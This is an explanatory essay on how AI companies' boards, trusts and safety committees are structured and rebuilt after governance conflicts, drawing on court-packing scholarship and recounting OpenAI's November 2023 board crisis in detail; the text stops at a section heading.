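# How AI companies rebuild their boards and safety committees after governance conflicts

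## Who oversees an AI company, and how overseers can be replaced

The executives of the corporations that build the most advanced AI systems answer to a board of directors. The board, often five to twelve people, chooses the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and can dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts. Some AI companies have added other overseers because their founders regard the technology as dangerous. These include safety committees that can hold back a product, charities that control the business and trusts that pick directors.

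Disputes over who controls an AI company often end with changes to the bodies that oversee it. The best-known case is the crisis at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Between 17 and 21 November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then agreed to his return. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that most of the directors who had removed him then left. OpenAI has since rebuilt its board, safety committee and corporate structure.

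### What directors do, and what they owe

Most large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are Delaware corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *Board of directors* section, the board manages the company or directs those who do. Most directors work part-time, so in practice they supervise. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the usual chain of authority, in which the board selects and oversees the leadership, especially the chief executive, and the leadership hires and manages everyone else.

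A board has almost complete power over a chief executive, which directors exercise together by majority vote. OpenAI's first bylaws, which took effect in January 2016, are typical. They allowed the board to remove any officer with or without cause, subject to the terms of any employment contract. OpenAI filed these bylaws with California's attorney general in its *Initial Registration Form* (2017).

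A board's weak point is that it learns about the company largely from the people it is supposed to judge. The Delaware Code allows for this by giving full legal protection to directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's own officers. The rule is sensible, since part-time directors cannot check everything themselves. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

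Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act with care and to put the interests they serve ahead of their own. The kind of organisation determines whose interests those are. In a conventional Delaware company, directors may weigh the interests of workers, customers or the public only so far as doing so benefits the shareholders financially, according to the law firm Cooley's note *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

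A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Delaware created the form in 2013. The Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* section requires the board to balance that benefit with shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. According to Wachtell Lipton (2026), a Delaware court held in July 2026 that directors of such a company need not maximise shareholder value even when they approve a change of control.

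However, little compels directors to use this latitude. Under the same Delaware Code section, directors do not owe a duty to a member of the public just because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, concedes that the form lets directors balance public interests but makes them accountable only to shareholders.

Directors of a nonprofit owe their duty to its charitable purpose, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware can act against directors who neglect it. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees, bases much of its case on the contrast with public benefit corporations. It argues that only shareholders can sue over how directors of such a corporation balance profit against other interests, and that shareholders have a financial reason to favour profit.

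### How directors get their seats

Shareholders elect the directors of an ordinary company. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings of stockholders* section, they vote at an annual meeting, normally with one vote per share, and the candidates with the most votes win. Holders of a majority of the shares can also remove a director or the entire board without giving a reason, but they generally need cause if directors serve staggered terms.

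Directors cannot remove a fellow director. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* cites *Kurtz v. Holbrook*, a 2010 case in which Delaware's Court of Chancery struck down a proposed bylaw to shrink a board because it conflicted with the rule on removal. A board majority allied with the chief executive can therefore outvote a dissenting director or decline to renominate them, but cannot remove them.

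Under Delaware law, a nonprofit has "members" instead of shareholders and defines for itself who they are. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws made the directors the only members, for as long as they served on the board. The directors therefore elected their own successors, an arrangement lawyers call a self-perpetuating board. They also set the size of the board, and only they could amend the bylaws.

According to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, OpenAI's board grew from three directors in 2016 to five in 2017 and eight in 2019, and was "answerable only to itself" throughout. The original bylaws capped the board at seven, so the members must have raised the limit by then.

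These bylaws also let directors, acting as members, remove a colleague at any time, with or without cause, which directors of an ordinary company cannot do. They could do this by written consent, without a meeting or advance notice, if enough of them signed to carry a vote of the full membership, which means four signatures on a board of six. Later amendments may have changed the procedure before 2023. Independent directors could use such a rule to remove an executive from the board, but a bloc loyal to the executive could also use it to remove the independent directors.

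An outside trust can also hold the power to appoint directors. A Delaware company's charter may give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and then only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, created such a class, Class T, and gave it to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company themselves. Class T shares carry the right to elect directors but no claim on profits.

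According to Anthropic, its board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees elect their successors. The trust is therefore self-perpetuating, like a board that elects its own members. It sits one level above the board and further from the chief executive, but its membership still depends on who made the first choice. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, described the design to Stokel-Walker as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

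### Committees, independent directors and observers

Boards divide their work among committees. A committee consists of one or more directors and can exercise the full board's authority within the limits of the resolution that created it. It cannot amend the bylaws or settle matters that the law reserves for shareholders. Under the default rules in the Delaware Code, a majority of a committee's members is a quorum, and a majority of those present carries the vote. If three members of a four-person committee attend, two directors can therefore decide for the company.

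A board majority can usually replace a committee's members, narrow the resolution that gives the committee its powers, or dissolve it. Under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, for example, a majority of the directors in office could create a committee and decide how to appoint and remove its members. The board's control is limited only where the committee's powers rest on something the board cannot change alone, such as a charter provision that needs a shareholder vote or an agreement with a public authority. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay or halt a model release, has had some backing from such an agreement since October 2025, when the company accepted the California memorandum, a set of governance conditions from the state's attorney general.

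Advisory committees are weaker than board committees. OpenAI's bylaws allowed outsiders to sit on advisory committees, but these committees could only make recommendations and carry out the board's decisions. A company can call either kind a "safety committee", so the resolution that created the committee matters more than its name.

An independent director does not work for the company and has no financial or other tie to it strong enough to sway their judgement. Companies differ on which ties they allow. When OpenAI took on investors in 2019, it allowed a minority of directors to hold financial stakes but barred those directors from voting where investors' interests and the mission might conflict (OpenAI, 2019). Fortune (2023) reported that by November 2023 no director could hold a financial interest.

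Whether a director works for the company is a separate test of independence. Altman told Congress in May 2023 that most of the board was independent, but after further departures company executives held three of the six seats. Neither test covers friendship, gratitude, or whether a director owes the seat to the chief executive they supervise, so a board whose directors almost all count as independent can still be reluctant to challenge that person.

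A non-voting observer attends board meetings and can usually read the papers and speak. Investors often ask for this position when they want information without a director's legal duties. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, is a director of the nonprofit but only an observer on the board of the business, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. He can hear what the business is planning while owing his duty only to the nonprofit, but he cannot vote on the business board's commercial decisions.

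### How three AI companies were set up

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc. In 2019 it created a company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could take investors' money. OpenAI capped their returns, at 100 times the investment for the first round, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC*, an investment agreement from April 2023, put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit and warned that the company might never make one. Microsoft invested billions but, according to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*, had no board seat.

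By November 2023 there were six directors. Altman, the president and chairman Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner did not. No investor could vote any of them out, and Confino (2023) traced both the dismissal and the power struggle that followed to this unusual independence. Investors and employees did have leverage of another kind, since the company could not run without their money and labour. (Since October 2025 the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group.)

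Shareholders elect some of Anthropic's seven directors, and the trust appoints the others. Before the company sold shares to the public in November 2026, common shareholders controlled two seats, investors with preferred shares one and the trust four, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). One of the trust's seats was empty at the time, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and the chief executive could normally break a tie. The trust can thus lose its majority by being slow to fill a seat, even if the rules stay the same. In the share sale, the co-founders took 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

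Google DeepMind has the simplest oversight structure of the three. Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014 and made it a subsidiary. Google's parent company, Alphabet, therefore controls who supervises the lab, and Alphabet's shareholders elect its directors. OpenAI's founders set up a nonprofit partly in reaction to this. According to Not for Private Gain, they did not want a company ultimately responsible to shareholders to build the most powerful AI.

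### When replacement restores a check and when it removes one

Here, reconstitution means a change in an oversight body's members or powers that is large enough to alter whom the body answers to. Replacing one retiring member with a like-minded successor would not count. The departure of most of a board within a week would count, and so might a resolution that took away a safety committee's power to stop a release, even if every member stayed.

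Replacing overseers is often how accountability works. Directors who miss a fraud, or who cannot explain why they dismissed a chief executive, have failed at their job, and somebody should be able to replace them. Delaware law makes it easy for shareholders to do so for that reason. An overseer nobody can remove is also a problem, and critics of OpenAI's old board had a fair point when they asked who it answered to.

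Problems arise when the people being overseen gain a say in who oversees them. A familiar comparison is court-packing, in which a government changes a court's membership so that the court will side with it. For companies, this is only an analogy, and it needs careful tests before anyone uses it as an accusation.

Even experienced advisers can ask a board for both dissent and loyalty. *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023) collected specialists' advice for the company a week after Altman's return. Patricia Lenkov, head of an executive search firm, wanted a larger board with more dissenting voices, to guard against groupthink. She also wanted the directors to show "their unequivocal support for Sam Altman". Both requests are reasonable for a company that had nearly collapsed, but a board that has just promised unequivocal support would find it hard to dismiss Altman again.

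Outsiders have little evidence for telling the two kinds of change apart. In both cases, the company can replace some directors and announce stronger governance. Much of the evidence that would distinguish them, such as who proposed the new members and what the old ones had been about to do, stays in private minutes. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because the law requires so little disclosure. Each rebuilt board or committee should be judged by whether its members are still able and willing to say no to the chief executive.

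## How to tell packing from repair

Governments that change a court's membership usually say they are repairing it, and some are. Constitutional scholars have tried to work out how to tell repair from packing, and much of their work can help in judging changes to a company's board.

### What counts as court-packing

In *Comparative court-packing*, David Kosař and Katarína Šipulová (2023) define court-packing by five features. First, the membership of a court changes. Second, the change is irregular, meaning that it departs from constitutional rules or settled conventions. Third, somebody brings it about, so a judge's death alone does not count. Fourth, it affects an existing court, not a newly created one. Fifth, it produces a new majority or weakens the old one.

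A government can pack a court by filling a single seat, if the previous holder had the deciding vote, or by gaining control of only the panel that hears the important cases. When Hugo Chávez enlarged Venezuela's Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32, he distributed the appointments to give himself a majority in every panel. Control of a company's safety committee can matter in the same way.

Kosař and Šipulová leave motive out of the definition because they think outsiders can only guess at it. They also disregard what the new judges do later. If a president adds seats to gain a loyal majority, that is packing even if the new judges defy him.

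They sort the methods into three strategies. Expanding a court means adding seats. Emptying it means cutting seats, leaving them vacant or keeping sitting judges away from cases. Swapping means replacing judges without changing the size of the court, for example by lowering the retirement age, threatening judges until they resign or offering them something better. In 1965 Arthur Goldberg left the US Supreme Court to become ambassador to the United Nations, which freed his seat for a close friend of President Lyndon Johnson. Such an exit is hard to classify because the judge agreed to go. Directors also tend to resign, so swaps are the most useful comparison for boards.

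In *Court-Packing*, Joshua Braver (2020) defines packing more narrowly and includes motive. He defines it as changing the number of seats on the US Supreme Court mainly to alter its ideological balance. Congress has changed that number seven times. In *The History and Legitimacy of Court Expansion*, Thomas Keck (2020) treats proposals to alter the Court as a recurring feature of its history.

Braver thinks the count is misleading. Congress added seats in 1807, 1837 and 1863 to supply judges for new regional circuits, where the justices had to hear cases at the time. The other four changes came from two partisan fights. In 1801 the outgoing Federalists cut the Court from six seats to five to deny Thomas Jefferson an appointment, and Jefferson's party reversed the cut a year later. In 1866 Congress cut it from ten seats to seven to stop Andrew Johnson from appointing anyone, then enlarged it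 in 1869 under a president it trusted. Braver counts only the 1866–69 episode as successful packing.

Kosař and Šipulová's definition fits company boards less well, because most changes to a board follow the bylaws and few would count as irregular. Nancy Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, describes a closer match that she calls executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader weakens the checks on their own power one at a time and by legal means, such as a vote in parliament or a referendum. In 2010, for instance, Turkish voters approved constitutional changes that let the president name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court.

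Bermeo explains why such changes are hard to oppose. Democracies amend their institutions all the time, so a bad purpose is difficult to prove. The weakened institutions may also have had serious faults, in which case anyone who defends the institutions loses credibility. Both difficulties arise when a company replaces directors who handled a crisis badly.

### Four cases in numbers

By 1937 the US Supreme Court had struck down several of Franklin Roosevelt's main economic laws. Three months after winning re-election in all but two states, Roosevelt proposed adding one justice for each sitting justice over 70 who had served at least ten years and declined to retire. Six of the nine justices were over 70, so he could have appointed six more at once, for a court of 15. He justified the plan by calling the Court inefficient, a claim the justices quickly refuted. According to Siegel (2017), in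 *some notes on court packing then and now*, the Senate Judiciary Committee called the bill a violation of "the organic law", and opposition to it crossed party lines. The bill failed.

By the end of 1941, deaths and retirements had allowed Roosevelt to nominate seven of the nine justices, so he got his majority without the bill. Those seven made up 78 per cent of the Court, while the bill would have given him 40 per cent of a larger one. Only the bill was an attempt at packing, because it would have created the vacancies he filled.

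In Argentina, President Carlos Menem raised the number of Supreme Court judges from five to nine in 1990. The four new judges needed only one of the other five to join them to form a majority. The court ruled for the government so reliably that Argentines spoke of the "automatic Menemist majority". In 1994 Menem introduced a constitutional reform that appeared to reduce his powers and strengthen the independence of judges. He could do this safely because his appointees were already in place. The number of seats returned to five in 2006.

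Hungary's government took several steps to gain control of the courts. After 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had enough seats in parliament to amend the constitution alone. It enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15, which gave it four appointments, although Orbán needed several more years to control the court fully. In 2012 it lowered the retirement age for all judges from 70 to 62, which opened 274 posts, mostly on higher courts. The government defended this as a way to give public officials a common retirement age.

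The size of Poland's 15-member Constitutional Tribunal never changed. Before the 2015 election, the outgoing parliament chose five judges, two of them for seats that would become vacant only after the vote. President Andrzej Duda refused to appoint the other three, who had been validly chosen. The new parliament, led by the Law and Justice party, then filled all five seats, although it was entitled to fill only two. Kosař and Šipulová classify Duda's refusal as emptying, but the combined effect was a swap, since three validly chosen judges lost their places to three others. A resignation in January 2017 let the party appoint its eighth judge, which gave it a majority.

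The number of members who leave is therefore a poor guide to whether a change is packing. After Albania began vetting judges for corruption in 2017, five of the nine judges on its Constitutional Court were dismissed and three more resigned. That is a larger turnover than in any of the four cases above, yet European legal bodies supported it. When one of the dismissed judges appealed to the European Court of Human Rights, the court held that the need to clean up the judiciary came first. Albania could point to a serious fault in the old judiciary, and the dismissed judges could take their case to a court outside the country.

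### Whether packing can be a remedy

Scholars disagree about what a new government may do with a court its predecessor packed. Kosař and Šipulová consider all packing dangerous but accept it in rare circumstances. They give governments the most freedom after the fall of a dictatorship or when corruption has spread through the judiciary. In their view, a government that only wants a more efficient or more representative court should first win support from other parties, voters in a referendum, or outside experts.

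A response to earlier packing falls between these extremes. It must come reasonably soon and be proportionate, so that it cancels the earlier advantage without creating a new one. Law and Justice had a real grievance in Poland, because the old parliament had chosen two judges too early. Taking back those two seats would have been proportionate, but taking five was not. Kosař and Šipulová admit that their rule helps little when the earlier packing affected the entire court. A proportionate response would then replace every judge, and the next government could claim the right to do the same.

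Braver fears that cycle most. US federal judges serve for life, so a party that loses its majority to packing can regain it only by adding more seats. Kosař and Šipulová cite a model of such retaliation in which the US Supreme Court grows to 23 judges within fifty years. Still, in a shorter essay, *The Myth of Recurrent Court-Packing* (2020), Braver grants that packing "may even prove necessary" and objects only to defending it with bad history.

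Tom Daly's *"Good" Court-Packing* (2022) makes the fullest case that court-packing can repair a damaged democracy. Daly would consider the state of the democracy, the stated purpose, the alternatives, the quality of the deliberation and the risk that others will repeat the tactic. He also warns that changes in Turkey and Argentina were defensible at first but later went wrong. Rosalind Dixon also gives weight to purpose and alternatives in *Court-Packing in Comparative Perspective*, published on the blog of the International Association of Constitutional Law (IACL-AIDC).

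Mark Tushnet doubts that anyone can judge packing separately from the political programme it serves. In *Court-Packing*, on the same blog, he calls Kosař and Šipulová's attempt to do so the best available but says it fails. If he is right, people will always see a new board as a repair if they like the chief executive's plans and as packing if they don't. Many arguments about OpenAI fit this pattern, which is a reason to look for tests that both camps could accept.

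The stated purpose of a board change is a poor test of whether it is packing or repair. Bermeo examined twelve successful coups between 1990 and 2012 whose leaders had promised to restore democracy. Political and civil rights later improved substantially only in Lesotho. Coups are far more violent than boardroom disputes, but people taking control have the same incentive to promise reform in both.

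Hungary is testing these arguments again now that Orbán has lost power to Péter Magyar's party, Tisza. In July 2026 Magyar dismissed the country's president and Péter Polt, the head of the Constitutional Court. Jakub Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, called the dismissals perilous but necessary. Later that month parliament hurriedly elected a new constitutional judge, and critics compared the haste with Orbán's methods, according to HRT's *Magyarova Tisza u "žurbi" imenovala novog suca ustavnog suda* (2026).

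In September Tisza was about to elect five more judges by itself. Népszava's *Alkotmánybíróság* (2026) reported that the candidates were clearly qualified and that judges from outside the Fidesz camp would still be a minority of the court's 15 judges. That share is restrained, but Tisza was using selection rules inherited from Fidesz, which let any party with two-thirds of parliament choose judges alone. The court's independence would still depend on who wins the next two-thirds majority.

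### Six questions for a company

The following questions adapt this literature to boards and their committees. They are new, and none of the scholars above has endorsed them. Because motives are hard to prove, the questions concern facts that an outsider might be able to establish.

1. Did the person overseen bring the change about? An executive can demand new directors as the price of staying, or can rely on investors and employees to demand them. A letter of resignation does not settle the matter, since judges have also "resigned" under threat or in return for a better post. At OpenAI the answer depends on the terms of Altman's return in November 2023.

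2. Who chose the replacements? The new members' reputations are weaker evidence than the list of people who could propose or veto them. Well-qualified judges can still owe their seats to a single party, as in Hungary. The first choice matters most where members elect their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do.

3. Did someone independent judge the original complaint, and did the company publish the findings? A repair presupposes a fault. When directors dismiss an executive, each side accuses the other of failing the company, and only an inquiry that neither side controls can show who was right. Ukraine went as far as bringing in foreign experts, under a retired English judge, to screen candidates for its anti-corruption court. An inquiry that reports privately to the new directors may satisfy them, but it gives outsiders almost nothing to check.

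4. Did the new body gain or lose powers and information? Overseers can keep their seats and lose their influence. In Poland the tribunal's new president sent its vice-president on compulsory leave, so he heard no cases in the last months of his term. A committee that can halt a product but learns about it on the day of release is not much better off. New powers also count for less if executives grant them only after choosing who will hold them, as Menem did.

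5. Can an outsider enforce the terms? Speed matters as well as legal authority. The European Union's top court ruled against Hungary's lower retirement age only after the judges had gone, and those who had led courts could not get their leadership posts back. When Poland tried something similar in 2017, the same court suspended the law while it considered the case, and the president of the Polish Supreme Court returned to her post. For OpenAI, the question is whether the attorneys general could act in time on what the company promised them in 2025.

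6. Has the body ever acted against management's wish? Kosař and Šipulová refuse to let judges' later conduct justify packing, and with good reason, since any government could then pack first and hope for vindication. Later conduct can still show whether a check works today. A documented refusal or delay on something that mattered to executives is strong evidence. A record without refusals is harder to read, because executives may have dropped plans that they expected the body to reject. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee faces this test directly.

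The first three questions are mainly about whether the change was packing, and the last three are mainly about whether the body can still restrain anyone. The answers may conflict, because directors picked by a chief executive may still resist that executive, while directors found through a careful independent search may never refuse anything. If executives forced the old members out and picked the new ones before an independent party examined the dispute, the change resembles packing even if everyone followed the bylaws.

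### Why directors are not judges

The most serious objection to the comparison is that directors, unlike judges, ought to be removable. Judges need secure tenure because they must rule against the powerful, but directors look after an organisation on behalf of others and have no such claim to their seats. Directors also share responsibility for the company's success, so they need to work with its executives in a way that would be improper between a judge and a party to a case.

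The objection also weakens the main argument against packing. Braver considers packing dangerous because life tenure makes new appointments irreversible. The cut of 1801 did little lasting harm because the next Congress could repeal it. Shareholders can usually vote out directors they regret choosing, so they don't need to enlarge the board each time control changes hands.

This is right about removal. The departure of directors, even most of them at once, should not count as evidence of packing, and none of the six questions counts it. But the power to remove directors belongs to shareholders, or to the members of a nonprofit, not to the chief executive as such. An executive who can force directors out can use a rule meant to hold directors accountable to escape their oversight.

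An easy reversal also depends on independent voters. Where directors elect their own successors, as at OpenAI's nonprofit, no shareholders can vote out a board that the chief executive has filled with allies, and its influence may outlast the people who created it. Where founders hold most of the votes, the voters may be the people the board is supposed to supervise. A committee whose job is to stop unsafe products resembles a court more than an ordinary board does, because its members are of little use unless they can refuse the executives without losing their seats.

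## How OpenAI's board lost its seats in November 2023

Three of the four OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 resigned within a week, according to Courthouse News, although no investor, employee or customer could vote them off the nonprofit's board. They resigned because OpenAI's employees could leave for another employer and take most of what made the company valuable with them.

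### A board split in half

OpenAI's board began 2023 with nine directors. Three left that year, and the other six could not agree on who should replace them. The most detailed account, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, describes clashes between Altman and other directors over the three open seats. It is a reprint of New York Times reporting that drew on more than 25 interviews. In *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, the programmer Simon Willison summarises earlier reporting that the directors had been fighting for more than a year, partly over these replacements.

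The vacancies left the board with three executives (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and three outsiders (D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner). If the four-vote rule for removing a director still applied, neither group could remove anyone without a vote from the other. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger thezvi considers it a serious blunder that Altman, who by thezvi's count had five loyal directors out of nine, let three of them go without filling their seats. Directors' loyalty is hard to judge from outside the company, but the departures clearly gave each remaining vote more weight.

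In October, Toner and her colleagues at a Georgetown University think tank published a paper that praised Anthropic for delaying a product and avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off. Altman phoned Toner to complain, and she offered to write the board an apology. According to the Star-Advertiser, Altman then told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. McCauley called this "absolutely false". An OpenAI spokesperson said Altman remembered the conversations very differently. According to Fortune (2024), Toner later said that Altman had lied to directors to push her out.

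Removing Toner would have left five directors, three of them executives. The executives needed one outsider's vote to remove her, so a claim that McCauley already favoured it could have mattered. But by then the executives were no longer united. Sutskever had lost confidence in Altman, which gave the outsiders the fourth vote they needed.

### The vote

On 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner held a 15-minute video call and voted one by one to dismiss Altman. The vote was 4–0, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). Altman and Brockman took no part. The four believed Altman had been dishonest with them, an accusation that lawyers and a court later examined. They also removed Brockman from the board.

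The directors acted quickly and secretly because they feared Altman would rally his supporters if he heard of the plan. The secrecy protected the vote, but it also left nobody outside the board ready to defend the decision the next day.

### Five days

At about noon on Friday 17 November, the four told Altman. He promised to support an interim chief executive, then changed his mind within hours. The board gave the interim post to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, phoned her for an explanation, but she had none. Nadella then asked D'Angelo whether Altman had done anything nefarious, and D'Angelo said no.

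That afternoon the directors told about 15 OpenAI executives that Altman had lied to the board, but said they could not elaborate for legal reasons. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the directors' duty could not be to let the company die. Toner replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". Brockman had already quit, and the executives told the directors that they would all quit too unless the directors resigned that night.

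On Saturday morning D'Angelo and McCauley phoned Altman and asked him to help stabilise the company. More than two dozen supporters gathered at his house to press for his return. Murati joined them and told the board that she could not stay on as interim chief executive. Fortune (2023) relayed a report that investors planned to join Microsoft in threatening lawsuits and withholding computing power. The directors began to consider taking Altman back, provided that new board members could control him. Both sides accepted Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, who also helped them negotiate.

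On Sunday Altman and his allies told the board to resign by 10 a.m. or everyone would leave. The deadline passed, and D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner negotiated all day from their homes. Chang (2023) reported an impasse over the board's role and membership. The sides also disagreed over whether Altman should regain his board seat and whether a law firm should review his leadership. That evening the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Only about a dozen employees attended his first staff meeting. Just before midnight Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new lab at Microsoft, and invited their colleagues to follow.

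The staff letter, which appeared on Monday, called on the directors to resign, appoint new independent directors and reinstate Altman and Brockman, according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. The signers warned that they might otherwise move to Microsoft, which had assured them there were jobs for everyone. About 500 people had signed at first and more than 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97 per cent) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

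Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal, leaving the three outside directors alone. The Irish Times reported that investors were exploring legal action against them, but the three refused to resign and were prepared to see whether the staff would really leave.

On Tuesday D'Angelo and Altman spoke directly. D'Angelo proposed Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, as a director, and Altman liked the idea. Altman dropped his demand for a board seat and accepted an independent investigation into his leadership and dismissal. They had a deal by that night, and OpenAI announced it early Wednesday, according to Gordon (2023), in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*.

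Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman came back to help run the company, but neither regained a board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Summers and Taylor joined him, with Taylor as chair. Altman and Taylor told staff that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer, and Altman added that the company had lost no employees.

### What each side could do without a deal

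Each party's bargaining power depended on what it could do if the talks failed.

| Party | What it could do | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Outside directors | Keep legal control and run OpenAI under Shear | They might have had almost no staff |
| Altman and Brockman | Lead the Microsoft lab or found a company | They would have lost OpenAI |
| Employees | Follow Altman or join a competitor | They would have given up valuable equity |
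| Microsoft | Hire the staff and, reportedly, withhold computing power | It relied on OpenAI's research |
| Other investors | Sue or hold back new money | They had no vote on the directors |

The directors had the authority to appoint a chief executive, but they couldn't force employees to work for that person. Murati had sided with Altman, whom she replaced, and hardly any employees were willing to listen to Shear.

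OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing power. Microsoft had invested $13 billion and supplied custom-built supercomputers, according to Piedmont Exedra, and it held a licence to use OpenAI's technology. A Microsoft lab staffed by OpenAI's former employees could therefore have resumed much of the same work.

This weakened the directors' strongest position, their willingness to let the company fail. Toner's remark on Friday made sense if OpenAI's collapse would stop or slow work that the board considered dangerous. After Nadella's offer, the same people were likely to continue that work inside an ordinary company with no nonprofit above it. If they did, the board would have lost its influence by holding out, without making anyone safer.

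Toner described much the same reasoning under oath in 2026, as a witness in a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk had brought against the company, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. (The judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.) She testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). In her view, it made the employees' threat much more credible and gave Altman more power to demand his job back.

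Microsoft had its own reasons to make the offer. Nadella testified that he did not want the staff to found a separate company or be hired away by recruiters. Competitors were also trying to hire them, and Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, publicly offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries. Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company by 18 November, the day after the dismissal. But Microsoft also had a lot to lose if OpenAI broke up. Nadella described its reliance on OpenAI as "a massive dependency", according to GeekWire.

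Whether most employees would have left is less certain. In the letter, staff threatened to leave "imminently" unless the board gave way, but they also wrote, more softly, that they "may choose to resign". A former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. Wccftech, drawing on the same Business Insider reporting, says that staff did not want to join Microsoft. It puts typical pay at OpenAI at a base salary starting at $300,000, plus $2 million in equity over four years.

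Employees also stood to make a lot of money, because OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a price that valued the company at more than $80 billion. Key employees' stakes would have been worth over $10 million each, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, which assumed during the crisis that the sale would not happen. An unofficial summary of a New Yorker article, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, says that the investment firm Thrive Capital put its planned investment on hold and signalled that it would go ahead only if Altman returned. The sale survived, and a headline listed by the writer Gwern says OpenAI gave employees an extra month to opt in.

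The money gave employees a strong reason to want Altman back but a weaker reason to leave, because leaving meant giving up their equity. Microsoft's offer reduced that cost. The offer only had to be good enough that the directors could not safely assume employees would stay, even if it was not the employees' first choice. Altman later wrote that Microsoft was ready to welcome everyone if they "couldn't achieve our primary goal".

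Sutskever testified that he changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. Murati said in June 2026 that the company would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to restore order, according to iFeng Tech's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Both had helped to reverse Altman's removal, which gave them reasons to see it that way. Murati had also been in touch with Altman while she held his job. In texts quoted by Fortune (2026), he asked her whether things were moving in a good direction, and she told him they were "very bad".

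The board's silence did further damage. Its outside lawyer had advised the directors to say little in public about the dismissal. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business or safety practices. This ruled out the explanations most likely to win employees over, and the directors offered no specific alternative. Employees were left to weigh an accusation they could not check against a leader they knew. More openness might not have saved the board, but it would have given anyone with doubts about Altman a reason to hesitate before signing.

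### A correction or an escape from oversight

On one reading, staff and investors corrected a bad decision. The directors had put a company of 770 people at risk by dismissing Altman and would not say why they had done it. Nearly all the employees wanted him back, and they saw his leadership every day, unlike the part-time directors. Nadella was unconvinced by the board's explanation and called its handling "amateur city". The settlement was also a compromise, because Altman stayed off the board, accepted an investigation and had to work with D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him.

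On the other reading, the people being overseen forced out the directors overseeing them. thezvi argues that Altman deserved to be fired, and that he won because he was willing to destroy OpenAI and the directors were not. In this view, the board's power to fire him therefore meant very little in practice. Mak Yuen Teen, a corporate governance specialist in Singapore, said at the time that it was "unclear that any board would be able to oversee him", according to TechCentral. An analyst quoted in the same article expected the industry to scrutinize Altman more closely, but outsiders cannot dismiss a chief executive.

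These readings are compatible, because the directors may have had good grounds for the dismissal and explained them badly. It is harder to decide how much weight to give the employees' letter. Its 97 per cent support shows that the board could not govern, which was a serious problem whatever the board's reasons. The letter is much weaker evidence that the board was wrong about Altman. The signers had heard almost nothing of the case against him, many stood to lose a great deal of money, and refusing to sign became harder as more colleagues signed.

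The second reading better describes the effect on oversight. Employees demanded resignations, when they could have demanded a full explanation or an inquiry before anyone lost a seat. The final deal settled who would leave before any investigation had begun. Future directors could see that they might lose their own seats if they dismissed Altman, even for sound reasons.

### When employees turned on the president

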